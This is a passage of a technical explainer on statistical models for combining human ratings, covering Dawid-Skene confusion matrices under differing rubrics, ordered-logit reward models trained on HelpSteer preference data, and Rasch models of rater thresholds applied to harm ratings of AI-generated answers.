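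So the test shows that the map was good enough for pooling the ratings to help. It doesn't show that the map was right, because the researchers didn't compare it with any other. They could easily have checked how much the score depended on the map by refitting the model with a deliberately altered one.

The last column of the table gives the mutual information between one rating and the true label, or how much the rating reduces uncertainty about the behaviour. A rater using all thirteen labels would provide 1.48. Rubric I provides just as much because it omits only one behaviour, so "not in schema" identifies that behaviour exactly. Rubric II provides 59% as much because its "not in schema" label covers several behaviours. These figures come from the fitted model, so they depend on the map being correct.

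### Results on simulated ratings

Camilleri and Williams simulated ratings from the parameters they had just estimated, so that they could measure accuracy against a known truth. They compared their method with an ordinary Dawid-Skene model that pooled all the rubrics and treated "not in schema" as missing. This is a weak baseline because discarding those ratings distorts the prior. If a behaviour takes up 10% of the time but only half the segments have a label for it, dropping the "not in schema" moments for that behaviour makes it appear to take up only 5.3%.

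The main measure was macro F1. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are correct with the share of its true cases that the model finds. Macro F1 averages this over labels, so a rare behaviour counts as much as a common one. The map raised macro F1 from 0.785 to 0.864 but accuracy only from 82.5% to 84.5%, so most of the improvement was on rare behaviours. The map helped more when the simulated ratings came mainly from the two least informative rubrics, raising accuracy from 35.7% to 69.3% and macro F1 from 0.533 to 0.667.

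A more extreme simulation used one-versus-rest rubrics, in which a rater reports only whether a single behaviour is present. With six raters, seven behaviours and up to 50,000 moments, the model recovered the prior p(z) with an error of at most 2.3% of the average probability. The researchers drew the rubrics at random, so each rater used all seven. Under the rubric for grooming, the probability that a rater reports grooming when the true behaviour is z is one entry of ψ, and the seven rubrics together cover the whole matrix.

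Confusion matrices were harder to recover. With the four real rubrics and all thirteen labels, the average error was 11.3% of the average cell, or about 0.009. This is as large as the typical error rate it is meant to estimate, because a rater who is right 90% of the time has only 0.1 of probability to spread over twelve wrong labels, or about 0.008 for each.

In all of these simulations, Camilleri and Williams used the same map to generate the data and to fit it. The results show that the algorithm can recover the truth when the map is correct, but not what happens when the map is wrong.

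### When the map is wrong

Suppose the researcher's map translates grades 3 and 4 to a pass, but the pass-fail rater actually passes only grade 4 and never makes a mistake. Every grade-3 response then gets a fail. Since the map is fixed, the model can fit these labels only by setting ψ(3 | 3) and ψ(4 | 3) to zero. The fitted matrix matches the labels perfectly, but it wrongly implies that the rater mistakes every grade-3 response for a 1 or a 2.

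The same thing can happen with any map. If a rater has used only one rubric, a researcher can learn at most how often the rater gives each coarse label for each true grade. As long as the map has at least one fine label under every coarse label, the researcher can reproduce any such rates by assigning each coarse label's entire probability to one of its fine labels. No amount of data from such a rater can show that the map is wrong, because the researcher can't distinguish an error in the map from an error by the rater.

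The mistake may do no harm for the responses, because the calculation of q_i(z) uses only the sums, which are correct. It does harm when a developer uses ψ for another purpose, such as deciding which raters to dismiss or interpreting the same rater's labels under a different rubric.

The best protection against a wrong map is to have each rater work under several rubrics, because the model allows each rater only one matrix, ψ. If the strict rater also labels some responses with the full four grades and gives 3s to the grade-3 responses, no single ψ can fit both sets of ratings, and the poor fit shows that the map is wrong. A weaker clue is an apparent error that every rater makes, but only under one rubric. The mouse raters did change rubrics, so a badly wrong map might have shown up in the held-out scores if the researchers had tried alternatives.

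They suggest learning the map from data as future work. This requires items labelled under both rubrics. *Crowdsourced Semantic Matching of Multi-Label Annotations* (Duan, Oyama and colleagues, 2015) used the Dawid-Skene algorithm to learn a map between a set of six emotions and a set of ten, from 141 sentences with 30 annotations under each set. In the mouse data, no moment has even one rating under each of two rubrics.

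### Only the sums are identifiable

Even a correct map leaves part of the confusion matrix undetermined. Suppose other raters have established the true grades, and a new rater has used only pass and fail. For grade-3 responses, the data then determine only the new rater's pass rate, ψ(3 | 3) + ψ(4 | 3). An 80% pass rate could mean that the rater sees 3s correctly 70% of the time and mistakes them for 4s 10% of the time, or that these two percentages are swapped.

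The algorithm still gives a number for each cell. Without the imaginary counts, the expectation step divides every pass between the two cells in proportion to their current values. The maximisation step then adds the shares back up, so the ratio between the cells never changes. With the starting guess that Camilleri and Williams used, it would stay at 101 to 1.

Adding one imaginary count to each cell changes this by pulling the two values slightly towards each other in every round, though it adds no evidence. If the rater has passed 100 grade-3 responses, the difference shrinks by about 2% a round until the cells are equal. The final estimate is 0.4 for each, whatever the rater's real tendencies. If the algorithm stops early, the estimate will lie between the starting guess and an equal split.

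The difference matters when the rater switches to the four-grade rubric and labels a response 3. If the grades are equally common and the rater perceives the true grade 70% of the time, the label is correct with probability 0.7. The fitted matrix instead assigns probability 0.4 to grade 3 and 0.4 to grade 4. The developer would conclude that this rater can't tell good responses from excellent ones, although the rater had never had to distinguish them before.

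This also affects how far to trust the 11.3% error in the simulation. The "true" matrices there were estimates from the real data, with random changes of up to 0.05. Where the prior had filled a gap in the real data, it would tend to fill it the same way when the researchers refitted the model, which would count as successful recovery.

### When every rater cuts at the same point

The result depends more on the prior when no rater separates two grades. In the worked example, both raters put grades 1 and 2 on the same side of their cutoffs, so the two came out equally likely only because the example assumes that the grades are equally common. If grade 2 were three times as common as grade 1, it would come out three times as probable as grade 1, whatever the two raters said.

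Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels*, study this problem for raters who make no errors. They treat a rubric as a partition, a division of the fine labels into groups, and assume that the rubric for each item does not depend on its true label. If every rater uses the partition {1, 2} and {3, …, k}, labels 1 and 2 are indistinguishable. A mixture of partitions can separate labels that a single partition groups together. In the running example, the share of passes gives the combined frequency of grades 3 and 4, and the share of "excellent" gives the frequency of grade 4, so subtraction gives the frequency of grade 3. Adding a rater whose cutoff falls between grades 1 and 2 would give the frequencies of all four grades, even though no rater used all four.

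They use a number α between 0 and 1 to measure how much information a mixture of rubrics preserves. If two distributions of fine labels differ by some amount, the corresponding distributions of coarse labels must differ by at least α times that amount. If α is 0, the fine distribution isn't identifiable. If α is positive, the number of ratings their method needs grows as 1/α². For one-versus-rest rubrics used equally often, α is 2/k. With seven behaviours that is 2/7, so even with perfect raters, the bound on the number of ratings is about twelve times as high as with full labels.

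Real raters make errors, which can make the problem easier or leave it unchanged. Suppose many raters all use pass and fail, and each passes grade-3 and grade-4 responses equally often. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, note that when two classes produce the same distribution of labels, the data determine only the sum of their priors. A dataset with 30% grade 3 and 20% grade 4 would therefore produce the same distribution of labels as one with 5% and 45%, however many raters there were.

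Adding two four-grade raters to one such pass-fail rater does not solve the problem. The pass-fail rater's rows for grades 3 and 4 are identical, which leaves the total Kruskal rank at 9, one short of the threshold. Missing the threshold matters here because several different pairs of error patterns for those two grades would produce the same data. A third four-grade rater would solve the problem.

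If grade-4 responses pass more often than grade-3 responses, say 95% of the time against 70%, the pass-fail raters provide some information about the difference. Allman and colleagues prove that, for all but some exceptional parameter values, five raters with two labels each are enough to identify four classes, though not their names. Counting parameters does not reliably show whether a model is identifiable. They cite an example with three classes and four two-label raters, where the parameters are not identifiable even though there are 14 of them and the table of labels has 15 free numbers.

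Even when the classes are identifiable, it is hard to tell which grade each one represents. The assumption that raters are usually right, which was used to name the anaesthetists' grades, can separate the classes that usually pass from those that usually fail, but it can't determine which of the two passing classes is grade 4. For that, the researcher has to assume that better responses pass more often, and the model doesn't represent any order among its labels. The two passing classes can also be distinguished only through the raters' mistakes. If raters applied the pass mark perfectly, they would pass every response in both classes, and the two grades would be indistinguishable again.

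A continuous latent scale has the same limit in principle. *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (2026) explains that when qualities follow a bell curve of known width, some ways of partitioning them into coarse labels allow two different centres to produce identical labels, even with infinite data. On a single scale, though, one known cutoff is enough to find the centre. If 84% of responses pass, the average response must lie about one standard deviation above the cutoff. The known shape of the curve makes this inference possible, but only along the direction in which the raters cut. In a two-dimensional example from Fotakis and colleagues, every cut separates values of the first quality, so the average of the second remains unknown. Similarly, if raters pass or fail responses on accuracy alone, and accuracy and politeness are unrelated, no number of labels will reveal how polite the responses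 are.

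## Seven-level preferences in HelpSteer: thresholds shared by all raters

A Dawid-Skene model sorts items into categories but doesn't estimate the distances between them. An ordered-logit model does, by placing each judgement on a continuous scale and learning the thresholds at which raters move from one label to the next. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two NVIDIA datasets in which people compare pairs of responses. The ordered-logit model applies one set of thresholds to all raters.

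### Six options and a seventh label

Each rater reads a prompt and two responses, then picks one of six labels. The labels −3, −2 and −1 mean that response 1 is much better, better or slightly better, and 3, 2 and 1 mean the same for response 2. Raters can also reject both responses as invalid, but they can't declare a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* leaves out ties to make raters look harder for small differences.

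The seventh label, 0, comes from averaging. Three to five people label each pair. The researchers keep the three labels that lie closest together, drop the pair if those three span more than two points, and round their average to a whole number. The result can be 0 only if two raters find one response slightly better and the third finds the other slightly better. In every other surviving trio, including those that produce a +1, all three raters prefer the same response. About 22% of HelpSteer2's pairs have a 0.

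Selecting the labels that agree also makes the raters look more consistent. HelpSteer2's raw labels have a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping the pairs with a wide spread raises this to 0.843. Individual raters are less consistent when they repeat their own comparisons. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, on a five-point scale that allowed ties, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Their "slightly better" labels were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

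### Margins, weights and soft labels

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), depends only on d, the preferred response's score minus the other's. Developers have looked for ways to make the loss also depend on how strongly the rater preferred that response.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers subtracted a margin m from the score gap d, which makes the loss −log σ(d − m). They tried margins of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for four strengths of preference, and then 0, 1, 2 and 3. At a gap of 1, a margin of 3 raises the size of the gradient that pushes the two scores apart from 0.27 to 0.88. Accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons rose only slightly, from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins also drove the scores towards two separate clusters, and the researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such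 changes in the distribution of scores.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* instead multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counts three times. A reward model trained with this loss scored 92.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Models trained with the ordinary loss and the margin loss each scored 91.5%. With these weights, a minority of raters can outweigh the majority if their preference is much stronger. If one rater in three calls a response much better and the other two call it slightly worse, the weighted votes are 3 to 2 in its favour, and the fitted probability of preferring it is 0.6.

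Like the ordinary loss, both of these keep falling as the gap grows, even for a pair marked "slightly better". Soft labels remove that incentive. The developer assigns each label a probability p that the preferred response really is better, and the loss becomes

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

which is lowest when σ(d) = p. With probabilities of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, an example that Afsharrad and colleagues give, the best gaps are 0.6, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.9. The developer has in effect written a translation map from labels to reward gaps by hand.

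Afsharrad and colleagues trace soft labels to Apple's 2024 models. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar preference loss for the next generation of those models and reports that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a sample of preference data.

### Two, three or five levels

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, gave a justification for soft labels and studied how much each extra level helps. They note that Llama 3's developers collected four strengths of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

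Their argument depends on one assumption, that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the response. If that share is 70%, binary labels of 0 and 1 must average 0.7, and so must three-level labels of 0, 0.5 and 1. To make the assumption more likely to hold, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

Finer labels with the same average vary less. If the labels average 0.7 and raters choose between the two nearest levels, the variance is 0.21 for binary labels, 0.06 for three levels and 0.02 for five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1). Liu and colleagues prove that replacing binary labels with finer ones never increases Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

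They tested this with labels simulated from the scores of a large reward model, then measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level. Going from three levels to five added less than one percentage point for either model. The simulation satisfied the averaging assumption by construction, and its raters all meant the same thing by "slightly better". The table therefore shows how much finer labels can improve a reward model when the translation map is known and correct.

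A separate experiment varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size and showed no steady pattern. The Llama model scored 76.6% with no ties and 77.5% when three-quarters of the pairs were ties. When all of them were ties, it scored 44.2%, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

### Cutting the reward gap with thresholds

With an ordered logit, the developer no longer has to choose the values by hand. Let s be the score of response 2 minus the score of response 1. The model assumes that raters perceive this gap with a random error, which follows a logistic distribution, and that the label depends on where the perceived gap falls. Six thresholds, t₋₃ < t₋₂ < t₋₁ < t₁ < t₂ < t₃, divide the scale into seven intervals. The probability that the perceived gap lies below a threshold t is σ(t − s), so

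P(0) = σ(t₁ − s) − σ(t₋₁ − s)

P(+1) = σ(t₂ − s) − σ(t₁ − s)

P(+3) = 1 − σ(t₃ − s),

and the other labels follow the same pattern. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to minimise −log P(recorded label).

Each value of s produces seven probabilities, like one row of a confusion matrix. All raters share the same six thresholds, whereas a separate confusion matrix for each rater would have 42 parameters. A symmetric version, with t₋ₖ = −tₖ, has only three. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the label.

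Suppose s = 1 and the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5.

| Label | Perceived gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | below −2.5 | 0.029 |
| −2 | −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.047 |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.107 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 |
| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.245 |
| +2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.195 |
| +3 | above 2.5 | 0.182 |

Suppose another rater can only label response 2 worse, tied or better. This rubric is nested, so the translation map adds up the probabilities of the fine labels, giving 0.18 for worse, 0.20 for a tie and 0.62 for better. The outer thresholds cancel out of these sums. For example, the probability of "better" is σ(1 − 0.5) = 0.62, which depends only on s and the threshold at 0.5. A developer could therefore train one reward model on both raters' labels, as long as the raters share the two inner thresholds. The three-label rater's labels would help estimate the scores, but not where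 "slightly better" ends.

The continuous scale also covers a rater who must choose between the two responses. That rubric isn't nested in the seven labels, because it splits the 0s. If the rater's cutoff is at zero, the probability of choosing response 2 is σ(1) = 0.73, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Of the 0.195 probability of a tie, 0.109 goes to response 2 and 0.087 to response 1. HelpSteer's raters had to choose one of the responses, so the fitted interval for 0 describes the averaging procedure, not a judgement that any of them made.

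### Why scores and thresholds can grow without limit

In the example, a pair labelled +1 has a gap of 1, between thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.245. If every score and threshold were ten times as large, the gap would be 10, the thresholds would be 5 and 15, and the probability would be 0.987. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair's gap falls in the interval for its label, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by any number above 1 reduces the loss. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite set of scores and thresholds minimises it. In their experiments, the thresholds grew throughout training.

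The size of the random error normally sets the unit of the scale, so multiplying every gap and threshold by ten is the same as assuming that raters' errors are a tenth as large. If two raters disagreed about even one pair, for example by giving it +1 and +2, no gap could lie in both intervals, and enlarging the scale would eventually increase the loss. HelpSteer's published average replaces such disagreements with one label per pair, so a model that has memorised the labels can keep enlarging the scale without increasing the loss.

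Adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds, stops the growth. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. The penalty also helps set the unit of the reward scale, so a reward gap of 1 may not mean the same thing in two models trained with different penalties.

The model also assumes that raters are equally noisy on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) relax this assumption in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method trains a language model on preferences without a reward model. It fixes a margin for each strength of preference and lets the noise vary by prompt. They prove that the margins make a prompt's noise level identifiable only if they cannot all be written as differences between numbers, one assigned to each response.

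Suppose A beats B by a margin of 1, and B beats C by 1. If A beats C by 2, assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces all three margins, and the noise level is not identifiable. If A beats C by 3, no three numbers reproduce the margins, and the model's three comparison scores would determine the noise level. Most prompts in the data have only one pair, which is never enough to determine the noise level, so it is predicted from features of the prompt instead.

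### Results on benchmarks and preference strength

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on each dataset and compared the symmetric ordered logit with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. They tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which also varies the length and formatting of the responses. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the symmetric ordered logit and the best of the three older losses in each case.

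| Training data | Base model | RewardBench: ordered logit | RewardBench: best older loss | RM-Bench: ordered logit | RM-Bench: best older loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 77.9 | 80.0 (scaled) | 64.7 | 63.0 (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft) | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft) |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft) | 67.6 | 67.3 (scaled) |
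| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 74.9 | 75.6 (scaled) | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 76.4 | 73.0 (scaled) | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) |

The ordered logit wins seven of the twelve comparisons with the best older loss. These comparisons favour the older losses, because the best one was picked afterwards and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use. Averaged over the six models, the ordered logit scored 1.8 points higher than the next-best loss on RewardBench (the scaled loss) and 1.0 higher than the next-best on RM-Bench (the margin loss). Each figure comes from a single random seed. When the researchers retrained the Llama model with varying amounts of mild label noise, its RewardBench score moved between 80.8% and 84.6% without a steady trend, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

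Both benchmarks check only which response scores higher. To test whether the size of the gap between scores was also meaningful, the researchers predicted the label from −3 to +3 for 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. For the older losses, they froze the trained reward model and then fitted thresholds to its scores. The ordered logit had a mean absolute error of 1.060 levels, against 1.725 for the best of these fits, which used soft labels. It predicted 29.7% of the labels exactly and 72.5% to within one level, compared with at most 16.1% and 48.7% for the older losses.

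The three older losses are a weak baseline here. About 22% of HelpSteer2's labels are 0, so always answering 0 would be exactly right more often than any of them. Judging by the published distribution of labels, it would also have a lower mean absolute error, about 1.4. The thresholds were fitted on pairs that the reward models had already learned, which may explain the poor results, since score gaps can be much wider on those pairs than on new ones. The ordered logit clearly beats a constant guess, but the test doesn't show that thresholds must be learned alongside the scores to fit well.

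On HelpSteer3's validation data, the ordered logit predicted about 55% of the labels exactly and 85% to within one level. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 and a different distribution of labels, so the 55% can't replace the 29.7% exact accuracy on HelpSteer2's test pairs. On HelpSteer2's training pairs, the model predicted 60.2% of the labels exactly, about twice its test accuracy.

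Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordered logit made fewer and less severe errors than the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The number of wrongly ordered RewardBench pairs fell from 433 to 282, and the average score gap on those pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in the gap is hard to interpret, because the penalty on the thresholds also limits the size of the scores, and the Bradley-Terry model had no such penalty.

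### When raters' thresholds differ

In the label-noise test, the researchers moved each affected label one level up or down at random. With every label moved, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% with clean labels. Replacing labels with random ones lowered the score much more, to 75.7% when half were random and 53.2% when all were. The researchers call the one-level changes "systematic shift noise" and conclude that the thresholds absorb raters' systematic biases.

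The test doesn't include a systematic bias. Upward and downward moves are equally likely, so they mostly cancel out. A move never reverses a preference, because a +1 can only become 0 or +2. RewardBench checks only the order of the scores, and the corrupted labels still contain most of the information about order.

Shared thresholds could account for a bias common to all raters. If everyone exaggerated by one level and called slight preferences "better", the model could put the threshold for "better" where the one for "slightly better" had been. The scores would stay the same, although the data would no longer distinguish the top two levels.

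A shared threshold cannot account for biases that differ between raters. Suppose half the raters say "much better" when the perceived gap exceeds 1.5, and the other half only when it exceeds 3.5. At a true gap of 1, the two groups use the label 38% and 8% of the time, or 23% on average, which a shared threshold of about 2.2 would reproduce. At a gap of 3, they use it 82% and 38% of the time, or 60% on average, but the same shared threshold predicts 68%, so no single threshold fits both gaps.

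The scores become distorted if the two groups judge different material. With a shared threshold of 2.5, the model would infer a gap of 2.5 wherever raters say "much better" half the time, but the true gap would be 1.5 for the lenient group's pairs and 3.5 for the strict group's. The reward model could then overstate how much quality varies on the lenient group's topics.

HelpSteer3 may have this problem. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hired raters through Scale AI for general, science and coding prompts, and through a second company, Translated, for multilingual prompts. Labels in the Scale AI subsets cluster around −2 and +2, while the multilingual labels cluster around 0. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection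 of conversations. Neither explanation fits the whole pattern, because Scale AI's raters also labelled HelpSteer2, where the labels cluster around 0, and HelpSteer3's coding prompts also came from ShareGPT. Linking items would help separate a difference in thresholds from a difference in the responses.

Reward models trained on the two groups' labels also had different preferences. When the worse response was longer, a model trained on the Scale AI subsets fell from 84.6% to 59.8% accuracy, while a model trained on the multilingual subset fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A model trained on all the data scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, lower than both the Scale AI model (79.9%) and the multilingual one (82.4%). Giving each rater separate thresholds could correct for a company's raters being lenient, but not for their favouring longer answers.

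## Harm ratings: thresholds for each rater

Two examiners can agree about which candidate is better and still give different marks, because one is harsher than the other. Shared thresholds, like those in the HelpSteer models, cannot represent this. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, addressed the problem by adding a severity for each judge to a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had published in 1960. The result is now called the many-facet Rasch model, the facets being candidates, tasks and judges. It sets the odds between each mark k and the mark below it:

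log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = B − D − C − F_k.

B is the candidate's ability, D the task's difficulty, C the judge's severity, and F_k the height of the step from mark k − 1 to mark k. All four have the same unit, so raising severity by one unit has the same effect as lowering ability by one unit. Either change divides the odds of mark k rather than mark k − 1 by e, or about 2.7.

The researchers applied the model to an examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue samples for the microscope. Fifteen judges marked 287 candidates from 0 to 3 on 15 tasks, with three judges for each candidate. Severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51, so the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring marks were about 2.4 times as high with the most lenient judge as with the most severe. A pass mark of 30 out of 45 would have failed a candidate who scored 25 and passed one who scored 33, although their estimated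 abilities were 0.43 and 0.41.

### From severity to separate thresholds

A single severity moves all of a judge's thresholds up or down together. Linacre and colleagues also let the height of each step vary by judge. When there is only one task, that version reduces to

log [P_j(k) / P_j(k − 1)] = θ − τ_jk,

where θ is the item's position on the latent scale and τ_jk is rater j's threshold between labels k − 1 and k. At the threshold, the two labels are equally likely. A rater's severity is then the average of that rater's thresholds.

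Two raters with the same severity can still use a scale so differently that adding a constant to one rater's scores would not make them agree. Suppose one has thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3 for a five-point scale, and the other at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Both sets of thresholds average 0, so the raters are equally severe. For an item at 2, the first rater's most likely label is 4, with probability 0.57, and the second's is 5, with probability 0.75.

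The word "severity" is confusing when the scale measures harm. A severe examiner has high thresholds and gives low marks, but a rater with high thresholds for harm is lenient. "Strict" and "lenient" are clearer terms, where a strict rater has low thresholds and calls more things harmful.

Suppose an item's harm level is 1, and two raters label it "harmful" or "harmless". The strict rater has a threshold at 0 and says "harmful" with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The lenient rater has a threshold at 2 and says "harmful" with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. If the strict rater says "harmful" and the lenient rater says "harmless", their labels are compatible on the latent scale, since the first is evidence that the harm is above 0 and the second that it is below 2. For an item with harm level θ, the probability of this pair of labels is σ(θ) × σ(2 − θ), which is highest at θ = 1.

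### Fifteen raters of veterinary advice

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) used this model in *VETSCORE* for AI-generated answers to vets' questions. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, checks each against the sources it cites, and gives more weight to claims that could do more harm if they were wrong. To test it, they had fifteen students, recent graduates and practising vets rate the potential harm of 4,068 claims from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). For example, a drug dose is a 5 and the name of a statistical test is a 1. Three people, including at least one practising vet, rated each claim, so the average rater gave about 800 ratings.

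The raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (read like Cohen's kappa) of 0.467. Their fitted thresholds differed substantially, although their overall severities were similar.

One student, S03, had a threshold out of order. This can happen in a Rasch model, where each threshold compares only two neighbouring labels, but not in an ordered logit, where each threshold separates all the labels below it from all those above. If a rater in a Rasch model has three labels, with the lower threshold at 1 and the upper at 0, an item at 0.5 has a probability of 0.38 of getting each outer label and 0.23 of getting the middle one. The middle label is not the most likely one for any item. S03 therefore had at least one label that was not the most likely at any level of harm.

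Agreement statistics can miss disordered thresholds. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions, nine of them on five-point scales, about each of 5,990 social media comments. The thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were badly out of order, yet the models' alpha on the violence question was 0.758. A common remedy is to merge labels, as the developers of the original dataset had already done for human raters when they cut the genocide question from five answers to two.

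P03, a practitioner, was the outlier among the veterinary raters and agreed with several colleagues less than the others did. Kartáč and colleagues attribute this to P03's severity and thresholds. They conclude that the raters in general used the scale differently rather than scoring inconsistently, based on fit statistics that compare each rater's departures from the model's predictions with the random variation expected under the model. A value of 1 means the two match, and every rater's value was close to 1.

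However, the model estimates the expected variation from the same ratings. If all fifteen raters had labelled claims at random, each with their own usual mix of labels, the thresholds would reproduce those mixes, all claims would land at about the same point, and the fit statistics would still be about 1. The statistics do show, though, that P03 was not much noisier than the other raters.

The claims' estimated positions had a reliability of 0.76, meaning that about three-quarters of their variation reflects real differences between claims. Each position rests on three ratings, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.51 for a single rating. That is only slightly above the agreement of 0.467 before adjusting for raters' thresholds. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the adjustment should have made a larger difference if differing thresholds had caused most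 of the disagreement.

To turn positions back into scores, the researchers averaged the raters' thresholds and calculated the mean label that a rater with those thresholds would give. Such a rater would give a claim with a score of 3.43 a 4 or 5 half the time, so they used 3.43 as the cutoff for high harm in the human data. For AI judges they used a cutoff of 4 on the raw scores, although these judges were generally stricter than the humans. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 417 passages as containing an unsupported, high-harm claim, and 150 of these were false alarms by the human standard. In 74% of the false alarms, the humans agreed that the claim was unsupported but rated it less harmful. Estimating the judge's own thresholds could remove some of these false alarms, but the judge would probably then miss more of the passages that the humans considered high-risk.

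### Six thresholds or 42 error rates

Separate thresholds need only six numbers for each rater who uses seven grades, whereas a confusion matrix needs 42. For the fifteen veterinary raters, who use five labels, the totals are 60 for thresholds and 300 for confusion matrices. The difference matters most in preference datasets where each person has rated only a few dozen responses, too few to estimate 42 error rates.

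Separate thresholds also remove the need for nested rubrics. A pass-fail rater's single threshold can fall anywhere among a seven-grade rater's six thresholds, and the model estimates its position from the ratings, so the developer doesn't have to write the translation map by hand, as Camilleri and Williams did for the mouse data.

Sometimes one rater uses two rubrics, a fine one and a coarse one that merges some of the fine labels. In an ordered logit, merging labels just deletes the thresholds between them, but in a Rasch model, the probability of a merged label depends on all the original thresholds. The developer then has to add up the fine labels' probabilities or estimate a new threshold for the coarse rubric.

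The saving depends on assuming that all raters order items alike, apart from random error. As θ rises, every rater becomes more likely to give a higher label, whatever their thresholds. A confusion matrix has no such restriction, so it can describe a rater who uses 2 for serious harms and 4 for minor ones. Suppose one vet thinks a wrong dose is worse than a missed drug interaction, and another thinks the opposite. Changing their thresholds can change how often each vet gives a 5, but it can't make them rank the two errors differently.

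### Do raters order harms alike?

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, measured what they call responsiveness to severity, where "severity" means how serious a safety violation is. They ask whether a rater's scores meet two criteria:

- Ordering: the higher the score, the more likely the item's true severity is to exceed any given level.
- Discrimination: items above a given level of severity are more likely to receive high scores than items below it.

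Ordering is the stricter criterion, because a rater who uses 2 and 3 interchangeably, or even slightly reverses them, can still separate serious violations from harmless items.

True severity is unknown, so the researchers compare scores with a safe-or-unsafe reference label. Their discrimination measure is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures. Their ordering measure uses the share of unsafe items at each score. It goes up when a score has a larger share than the scores below it, and down when it has a smaller one. If the shares at scores 0 to 4 are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the measure is 0.67. If scores 1, 2 and 3 all have a share of 50% instead, it falls to 0.53.

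One study measured ordering and discrimination in the harm ratings, from 0 to 4, that people of different ethnicities, ages and genders gave to AI-generated images. When trained experts' labels served as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores but similar discrimination to other groups. For sexual images, ordering ranged from 0.34 for Latinx raters to 0.45 for White raters, while discrimination across the five ethnic groups stayed between 0.62 and 0.66. When the other crowd raters supplied the reference, Black groups were lowest on both measures. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, groups for whom religion was important had lower ordering scores.

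Mishra and colleagues argue that models with one latent scale treat such differences as misfit or residual error. Their results are evidence against the shared-order assumption, but weaker evidence than they may seem, because the ordering measure also falls when a rater leaves some scores unused, which unusual thresholds alone could cause. The researchers also reduced each group's ratings of an image to the most common score, so the results provide little evidence about individual raters.

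Differences in thresholds do not easily explain why the results change with the reference labels. A group's thresholds are the same whether researchers compare its scores with the experts' labels or the crowd's, so if everyone ordered images alike, roughly the same groups should stand out each time. Instead, the Black groups' scores matched the experts' labels about as well as other groups' scores did, but matched the rest of the crowd's worst. This suggests that the Black groups and the rest of the crowd applied partly different criteria.

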